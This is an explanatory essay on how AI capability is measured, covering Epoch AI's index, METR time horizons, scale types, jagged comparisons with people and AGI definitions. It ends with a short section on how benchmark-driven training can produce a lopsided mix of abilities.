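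The second part of the argument draws on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson: over decades of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on experts' understanding of a problem. Alexander recalls that in the 2000s and 2010s many experts dismissed "intelligence" as a mirage and thought progress would require linguists to work on language and neuroscientists to work on vision. OpenAI instead trained very large networks on huge amounts of text, and the result used language almost perfectly. Alexander infers that a bigger network with a better design and more data will do better at a very wide range of mental tasks, and explains chimpanzees' advantage over cows in the same way. Alexander accepts that the claim has limits, since people are not better than chimpanzees at everything.

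Critics object that people's abilities correlate partly because people are built in much the same way. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their body, but an AI system can lack any of these. A language model with no camera and a self-driving car with no language would each score zero on the other's tests, so neither can usefully be called smarter. The two halves of the SAT are also fairly similar, because both consist of written questions. On this view, "smarter" works for comparing systems of the same kind, such as GPT-2 and GPT-4, but not for comparing AI systems in general.

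The objection is right about AI systems as a whole. Every study of the general factor described here used language models or their close relatives, and adding chess programs and self-driving cars would weaken the correlations. But the objection is weaker for today's leading models than it was for those of 2023 because, as Epoch AI observes, most of them at least attempt the full range of tasks. Alexander could also reply that computing power and data connect different abilities in AI, as shared biology does in people. That would explain the correlations among language models, but it wouldn't help to compare a language model with a car.

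The bitter lesson supports a single general ability less strongly than Alexander suggests. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples of the lesson. In those fields a general method typically produced a specialised system, so the method's success in many fields doesn't show that a system trained in one will be good at the others.

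Rogers also distinguishes a "soft" reading of the lesson, that approaches relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Alexander's prediction about bigger networks depends on something close to the hard reading. If developers also have to commission expert examples and practice tasks for each new skill, human knowledge still matters, but it now enters through the training data instead of the program's design. A larger network would then get better at whatever its developers had collected data for, which is the contingent explanation.

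## What the distances on a capability scale mean

People who agreed on how to rank the leading AI models could still disagree about how far apart the models are. A ranking alone can't support many common claims about AI, because they depend on those distances. For example, "twice as capable" compares two amounts of capability, and "progress is accelerating" compares this year's gain with last year's.

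### Three kinds of scale

Ranking a pond, a bath and a kettle by how hot they feel gives an ordinal scale of temperature, which shows only their order. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

Saying that one temperature is twice as hot as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same two temperatures are 293 and 283, less than 4% apart.

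"Smarter" needs only an ordinal scale, while "accelerating" needs an interval scale and "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale. If we know only how three models released a year apart rank in capability, we could number them 10, 20 and 30, which makes progress look steady, or 10, 20 and 80, which makes it seem to accelerate.

A benchmark score of 40% means twice as many right answers as 20%, but that doesn't make the model twice as able. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one will both score 0%. Two models that score 100% may also differ in ability.

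### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues' solution was to stitch easy and hard benchmarks together into one long scale. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. It treats the general factor in those benchmarks as a quantity with a size. The method comes from item response theory, a family of models that estimate a test-taker's ability and a test's difficulty together from the scores. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

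$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped logistic curve $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, it gives these values:

| Score | Capability minus difficulty |
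|---|---|
| 27% | −1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | +1 |
| 88% | +2 |
| 95% | +3 |

Going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and so does going from 88% to 95%.

Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88% on the same benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The newer model is then 3 units above the old one, and the hard benchmark is 3 units harder than the easy one. If a third model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is 4 units above the old model, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

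Nobody observes these units directly. Their size depends on assuming that scores rise along a logistic curve, which is the usual choice. Suppose three models released a year apart score 27%, 50% and 73% on one benchmark. On the logistic curve, each model is one unit above the last, so progress is steady. Statisticians also use a lopsided curve, the complementary log-log, which rises gradually from 0% and levels off abruptly near 100%. On that curve, the second step is about a fifth smaller than the first, so progress is slowing. On the mirror image of that curve, the second step is about a quarter larger, so progress is accelerating. Data from many models can rule out a curve that fits badly, but several curves may fit about equally well.

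The index's zero and unit are arbitrary too. GPT-5 first scored 2.7, but Epoch AI later reset the scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the reset left the relative sizes of the gaps between models unchanged. GPT-5's new score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because the percentage depends on where Epoch AI chose to put the zero.

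Epoch AI warns that a score means nothing by itself, but describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This amounts to claiming that the scale is an interval scale, a claim that is only as sound as the assumption about the curve.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours and minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt them, and usually takes an average of the successful times as the length of the task. It then has each model attempt every task six times and fits a logistic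 curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. This is Epoch AI's formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon for 80% success was roughly one-fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon for 50% success would therefore have about an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and about a 20% chance of completing a 25-hour one.

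The same study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since grown faster. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

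Figures for individual models are imprecise. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that the true figure might as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The newest models could do nearly all of METR's earlier tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

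The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI system can work alone. METR says AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's task lengths also reflect the time needed by someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

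The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. Kwa reports that horizons for maths are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Epoch AI describes a calculation based on chess that would have given early-1990s computers horizons of hours or days.

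Models also do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's November tests, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon therefore describes performance on well-specified tasks with checkable answers.

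In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated models' METR horizons for 80% success from their scores on Epoch AI's index and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A large gap is unsurprising because the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks, but it shows how badly a conversion from one scale to another can go wrong.

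### Straight lines and exponentials

When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. An example with five imaginary models, released at equal intervals, illustrates what this implies.

| Model | Capabilities index | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130 | – | 15 minutes | – |
| Second | 135 | 5 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
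| Third | 140 | 5 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Fourth | 145 | 5 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Fifth | 150 | 5 | 4 hours | 2 hours |

A chart of the index is a straight line, while a chart of the time horizon curves upwards more and more steeply. Both charts describe the same five models, but progress looks steady on the first and explosive on the second.

Hours form a ratio scale, so a four-hour task is 16 times as long as a 15-minute one. It doesn't follow that the fifth model is 16 times as capable as the first. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) treated capability as proportional to task length when it reported that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The newsletter Understanding AI compared GPT-2's two-second tasks with GPT-5's three-hour ones and called the latter 5,400 times "harder". They are 5,400 times as long, but difficulty may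 not grow in proportion to time.

Kwa warns that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate. Even if the model needs human help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more labour.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not even be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It let difficulty rise along a flexible curve with the time a task takes people, whereas METR had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,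 though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian's model also gave each AI system an ability score that made no reference to hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR may therefore have been measuring a general ability at its tasks and expressing it in hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially.

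### The argument that there is no good y-axis

An August 2026 critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite argues that AI capability has "no good y-axis". It says that models can be ranked, at least roughly, but that no existing measure shows how much better one is than another.

Inferring an ability from a score takes two steps. The score has to measure something definite, such as success at answering maths questions, and that has to correspond to what people care about, such as being good at maths. The correspondence can be loose if the scores are only used for ranking. A pupil who gets 8 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4. But concluding that the first pupil is twice as good would require both steps to be nearly exact, and nobody believes they are.

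The critic compares Epoch AI's index to IQ. The step from 85 to 100 IQ points equals the step from 130 to 145 because test designers chose to fit the scores to a bell curve. The critic argues that the equal steps on the index likewise come from the logistic curve.

The objection to time horizons is that human working time may rise exponentially with difficulty. A child who has to work out 7 × 8 might take thirty times as long as an adult who remembers the answer, but few people would call the adult thirty times better at arithmetic. If working time generally rises this way, steady growth in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon, and the curve would be steep because of how long people take over hard tasks.

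Taking hours as a direct measure of capability also leads to odd conclusions. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. By that measure, the 7-hour gain from a single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. This is a good reason not to equate hours with capability, though it doesn't show that the logarithm of hours is any better.

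The critic also worries that people design benchmarks around current models. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, is useless for comparing them, so designers aim for tasks that separate today's models or those expected soon. Kwa confirms that METR mostly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two.

This could make progress appear to accelerate. Many benchmarks since 2024 have tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. These suit the "reasoning" models that arrived at about the same time, which work through a problem before answering. If tests shift towards what new models do best, those models' lead will look larger than it would have on the old mix of tests. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply, so a similar distortion could affect both measures. If so, the fact that Epoch AI's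 index and METR's horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024 would be weaker evidence than it seems.

The critic admits that the evidence for this explanation is inconclusive, and reasoning models may really have sped up progress. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics but not on a fourth, WeirdML, for which it had little data from before reasoning models. It notes that the three mostly cover programming and maths, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results, so the speed-up may not be general. The same caution applies to newer claims, such as METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

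### Rankings and forecasts without true distances

Some comparisons of distance, like rankings, stay the same under any change of scale that keeps the models in order. If GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 and GPT-4 above GPT-3, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on every such scale, because it contains the smaller gap. But whether the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 can depend on the scale. We can still call it larger if it is larger on every plausible scale, just as we can call one system smarter than another if it scores higher under every plausible set of weights.

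A measure can also be useful for forecasting without being a true interval scale. We can check a prediction that models will complete 40-hour software tasks by a certain date without deciding whether such a model is twice as capable as one that completes 20-hour tasks. Kwa considers the growth rate more important than any one model's horizon, and the growth rate is less sensitive to error. If METR had underestimated the length of every task by half, correcting the error would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

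*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested whether the trend holds when the human times are uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they would also change the doubling time. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

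Forecasts from the trend have got the direction right but underestimated the speed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, used the trend to predict the longest horizon at the end of the year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra's central guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November the longest horizon was about a working week, at the upper end of that range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

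Longer-range forecasts depend more on the shape of the curve. At the original rate of one doubling every six or seven months, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach it in mid-2027. Some forecasters also expect each doubling to take less time than the last. Kwa points out that changing the assumed rate of this speedup in one prominent forecasting model can move the arrival of the first AI able to automate coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to settle which rate is right.

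## Comparing AI systems with people

Epoch AI's index can rank AI models because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. That pattern does not hold when people take the same tests. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two benchmarks. On AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, people averaged 6.24 out of 15 and the model scored 13.2. On the original ARC puzzles, people averaged 64% and the model scored 41%.

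Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than the average person on AIME but lower on ARC. No single scale can rank the two correctly, because the more capable test-taker should then score higher on every benchmark. AI researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning far above human level in some domains and below it in others, in a pattern unusual in people.

A human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on the same test the AI system takes. The two baselines here come from very different groups. The AIME baseline comes from students who had to do well in an earlier exam to qualify, while the ARC baseline comes from people recruited online for LeGris and colleagues' study.

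### An index with four axes

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, faced this problem when it added people to Epoch AI's scale. For a version with one axis, it left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC. Leaving them out favours the models, because these are the tests on which people have the biggest advantage.

In September 2026 the lab published a version with four axes that keeps those benchmarks. Each AI model has four abilities instead of one. So does each of nine tiers of people, from average people to committees of domain experts, which the lab treats as additional test-takers. The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ has this general form:

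$$\text{score}(m,b) = c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's level of ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, $d_b$ is its difficulty, and $c_b$ is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 when each question has four options. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but the calculation did not converge.

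The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it and on almost nothing else.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract and visual puzzles) | Probably above average people, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath and questions on hazardous chemistry and biology | Above all nine human tiers |
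| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Below people, but nobody has tested them |

The models' lead over people in science is less impressive than the scores suggest. Domain experts scored 81% on GPQA Diamond and the best model 95%, and on the hazardous chemistry questions the figures were 43% and 81%. But every model since 2023 is above the human tiers on the science axis, and few people would say that the chatbots of 2023 were better scientists than a committee of experts. The lab's explanation is that these benchmarks reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research.

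People lead on the older tests only because of a gap in the data. Nobody has run the benchmarks that best define this axis on models newer than mid-2024, and models from that time already scored about 90% on most of them.

There is good evidence that one axis is not enough. The lab tested how well each version predicted scores left out of the data. The four-axis version did better by about 1,000 points on the lab's measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of 33. Left-out scores are a useful test because extra axes always improve a model's fit to the data but don't necessarily improve its predictions. The result doesn't show that there are exactly four abilities or how much of the gain comes from adding people.

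People's positions on the four axes are much less certain. The lab had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker, and many different sets of axes could explain them. To get a stable answer, it had to add two assumptions. The first favors results in which each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is better than the last. The second requires domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at all four abilities, and committees to be at least as good as their members. The second assumption largely prevents the index from finding jagged profiles in people, though it can still find them in machines. For example, the index cannot show that a group of experts is worse than generalists at puzzles.

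Even with both assumptions, the ten runs of the calculation gave two different answers. Four runs placed the human tiers lower on the agentic axis and higher on the fluid one than the other six did. In those four, the best models were still worse than average people at fluid intelligence but would soon pass every human tier at agentic work. Both answers fit the scores equally well and gave the best models the same positions, so the uncertainty is about the positions of the human tiers.

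### Definitions of AGI that start from a profile

Judging whether AI has reached human level overall still requires combining scores for different abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues do this with ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading version of the hierarchy psychologists use to describe human abilities. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100. In October 2025, they published scores of 27 for GPT-4 and 57 for GPT-5.

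| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The list of abilities comes from more than a century of research on people, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tailor it to get the answer they wanted. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the weights, the method of combining scores and the way human tests are adapted for machines are still matters of choice. Reaction time and similar skills count for as much as reasoning. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and maths counted double, but 50% if the three kinds of memory did instead.

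*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores also lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. Multiplying the ten scores avoids this, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero because neither could store long-term memories, and the measure would not show any of the progress between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They describe equal weighting as one of many possible choices and note that a system scoring 90% overall with no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which is an argument against their own method of adding up separate scores. They recommend publishing all the scores alongside the total.

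Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms, without combining the results into a single score. One milestone is to outperform the median person in all ten faculties, and a much harder one is to reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

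The framework still relies on choices about how to weight the tests within each faculty. Requiring success in all ten faculties also means that a system fails overall if it fails in one, however little that faculty matters for a particular job. This requirement is stricter than "median" suggests. If each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 among people, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten, so most people would fail the test.

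Nobody can yet say how current systems would do on the framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, because the profiles it contains are hypothetical. The paper reports large gaps in the available tests, especially for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Google DeepMind announced the paper together with a public competition to build the missing tests.

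### Matching abilities to tasks

To find out whether an AI system can do a particular job, an employer would only need to know which abilities the job requires, at what level, and whether the system has them, not the system's total score. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* illustrates this with a high jumper. A coach who knows that someone can clear two metres can predict what will happen at three metres, but couldn't predict this from knowing that the person cleared 85% of past jumps without also knowing how high the bars were.

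ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates how demanding test questions are on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as reasoning and attention as well as knowledge of different subjects. A written guide for each scale describes what a question has to be like to count as level 1, level 2 and so on. The first version rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Researchers can use these ratings to see at what level of each demand a model begins to fail.

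These scales suit comparisons with people better than Epoch AI's index does. Epoch AI's method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of whoever has taken it, so adding new models or people can change the scale. A rating on an ADeLe scale depends only on the question and the guide, so in principle a person and a machine could have profiles on the same 18 scales without either profile affecting the other.

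*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposed using the ratings to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, and reported results for 15 models. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method, ADeLe, assigned the first a higher chance of success about 82% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, and about 80% of the time for questions from tasks it had not seen. Guessing would do so half the time. For individual models, the figure for unseen tasks ranged from 73% to 85%.

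Such a small drop on unfamiliar tasks is encouraging, because a single benchmark average doesn't show which questions a model will fail. But the newest of the 15 models date from about the start of 2025, and the tasks are written questions. The result may not hold for predicting whether an AI agent will finish a week-long project.

The workplace study, from August 2026, applies the same idea to jobs. It estimated the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from their answers to about 19,500 questions. It also surveyed 410 employees, who each chose the five most important activities in their job and divided 100 points among the abilities that each activity needed most. A system's suitability for an activity was the average of its abilities, weighted by the employees' points.

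Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. When the researchers varied how much a strength could make up for a weakness, it lost first place in only one activity, and only at the most extreme setting. The activities mostly needed the same abilities, such as planning, memory and language, so the ranking hardly changed from one activity to another. Among these six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro can fairly be called the smartest for office work.

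The study did not measure how well suitability predicts success. Its scores show which system fits an activity better, but not how likely that system is to do the work properly. The researchers tested the method on simulated systems and recovered the rankings fairly accurately, but they had generated those systems using the method's own assumptions. They did not measure people's abilities, although they propose doing so next.

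Both methods assume that a system that can do a hard task can also do an easier one of the same kind. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a counterexample. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, but it failed on a board that was one move from the solution. When the puzzle was already solved, it made several moves instead of stopping. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

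The reason is that the model had hardly ever seen an easy board. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. People usually learn the easy cases first, so a board with one move left is easier for them, but for this model difficulty depended on how much a board resembled the training data. Large commercial models have seen far more varied data, but the example shows that human judgements of difficulty may not apply to a machine.

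In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence." She suggests adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't be assumed to solve a problem the way an adult would. As a warning, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people asking the questions.

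### The profile of late 2026

The best models are now much more capable than those in most of these studies, but their abilities are still uneven. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mollick (2026) notes in *The Organizational AI Gap* that betting markets had forecast a proof in 2035 and that one leading mathematician had expected none before 2050.

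The same month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This benchmark gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the human professional's. The model had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, but its work fell short of the professional's on more than half the projects. At the time, AI was helping to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

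A second professional would probably do worse than the first on some projects, so human level on this benchmark is likely below 100%. Scores have risen fast, from 2.5% for the best agent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 to about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Anthropic's table.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the remaining weaknesses. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition and calls it "Jagged AGI". The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. It also relies on an unstated choice about how to weight tasks, because deciding whether a system can do "most" of them requires a list of tasks and a way of counting them.

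Mollick asked the model to start a business that would need 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issue. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan in a semester. But he stopped before launch, so he didn't find out whether the model could run the business.

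Mollick also asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered 35 major works, and Mollick found no serious mistakes, but the first version was dull and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model gave confident interpretations without checking what Auden had said. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

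This is one experienced user's impression, and Mollick admits that vague instructions may have caused some of the trouble. It does suggest that AI's weaknesses are shifting from factual errors to lapses of taste and judgement, which are harder to test for. In a later essay, Mollick adds that AI is still a "single-player" technology, good at working with one person but not at coordinating a company of 10,000.

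### Whether AI will come to dominate people

These problems with comparing people and machines would matter less if AI outperformed people in every domain, because "smarter" would then be accurate however anyone weighted those domains. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes Mollick wondering how long the current phase will last.

*On Jaggedness* gives a reason to expect the gaps between AI and people to close. The usual explanation for these gaps is that evolution prepared people for tasks that mattered to their ancestors, such as recognising faces and reading other people's intentions. But AI has been catching up with people at those tasks too. If scientific judgement has the same evolutionary origin, there is no obvious reason for it to remain out of AI's reach.

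The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to over 60% in six months. In the four-axis index, AI models are already ahead of people on the science axis. If the index's trends continue, they will pass committees of domain experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027 and the top human performers on the fluid axis by mid-2028.

Morris and colleagues offer a way to measure whether profiles are becoming smoother. They calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task, cap these values at 3 in either direction, and take their standard deviation. This measure is 0 if the model is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, on every task.

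| Model | Maths (AIME) | Visual reasoning (ARC) | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model scores above the human average on both tasks, and jaggedness has fallen by more than a third. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration, since two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The fall also partly reflects the limits of the tests. The maximum AIME score, 15, is 2.5 standard deviations above average, so once a model is near the top in maths, any gain in visual reasoning makes its profile look smoother. A model with full marks on both tests would have a jaggedness of 0.47, even if its abilities beyond the tests' range were very uneven.

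A system can also beat people on average in a domain without beating them at everything in it. The 2023 models were already ahead of experts on the science axis, but they could not do an expert's research. Bhatia's puzzle solver would have looked superhuman in any test based on random boards. The evolutionary argument is selective because it includes only the ancestral skills that AI has acquired. People also evolved to handle objects, and reasoning about objects was among the weakest abilities of all six models in the workplace study.

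An AI system is therefore unlikely to be better than people at every ability soon. But to be "smarter", it only has to come out ahead under nearly every reasonable way of weighting those abilities, and the trends make that plausible within a few years for work done on a computer.

Even if two AI systems were both better than every person at everything, calling them "smarter than people" wouldn't rank them against each other, because one could be better at mathematics and the other at running a company.

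## The risk of training the wrong kind of intelligence

Developers partly control which abilities an AI system gains, and in what order, by choosing its training data, the tasks it practises and what counts as success. Those choices can produce a harmful mix of abilities even as the system's overall score rises.

A profile can be wrong in at least three ways:

- **Strong only where success is easy to score.** A system might write fast, correct code but be unable to tell whether the program is worth writing.
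- **Dangerous abilities before protective ones.** A system might learn to break into computers before it can help anyone secure them.
- **Rich in stored skill but poor at learning.** A system might do familiar work brilliantly and repeat the same mistake at anything new.

Training the wrong kind of intelligence is a different problem from training the wrong goals. A medical chatbot that aims only to help patients, but is much better at persuading them than at diagnosing them, will talk them into bad treatments. A skilled fraudster has the opposite problem, since their judgement is sound and they learn quickly, but their intentions are bad. The two problems also need different remedies, because improving the chatbot's goals would not improve its diagnoses.

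### Ten units of effort

A simple example shows how a developer could end up with a useless system and an excellent score. The developer has 10 units of effort to divide between two abilities, and each unit raises an ability by one point. Ability $x$, such as solving maths problems with known answers, is easy to score. Ability $y$, such as judging which problems are worth solving, is hard to score, so it barely affects the index customers and investors use to compare systems.

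$$x + y = 10, \qquad \text{index} = 0.9x + 0.1y, \qquad \text{usefulness} = \min(x, y)$$

Usefulness is the smaller of the two abilities because the work needs both.

| Effort on $x$ | Effort on $y$ | Index | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Starting from the top row, each unit of effort the developer moves to $y$ lowers the index by 0.8 and raises usefulness by 1, until the two abilities are equal, so a developer who cares only about the index will not move any effort to $y$.

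Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If both abilities counted equally, every split would score 5, and the index would give no reason to prefer the useful one.

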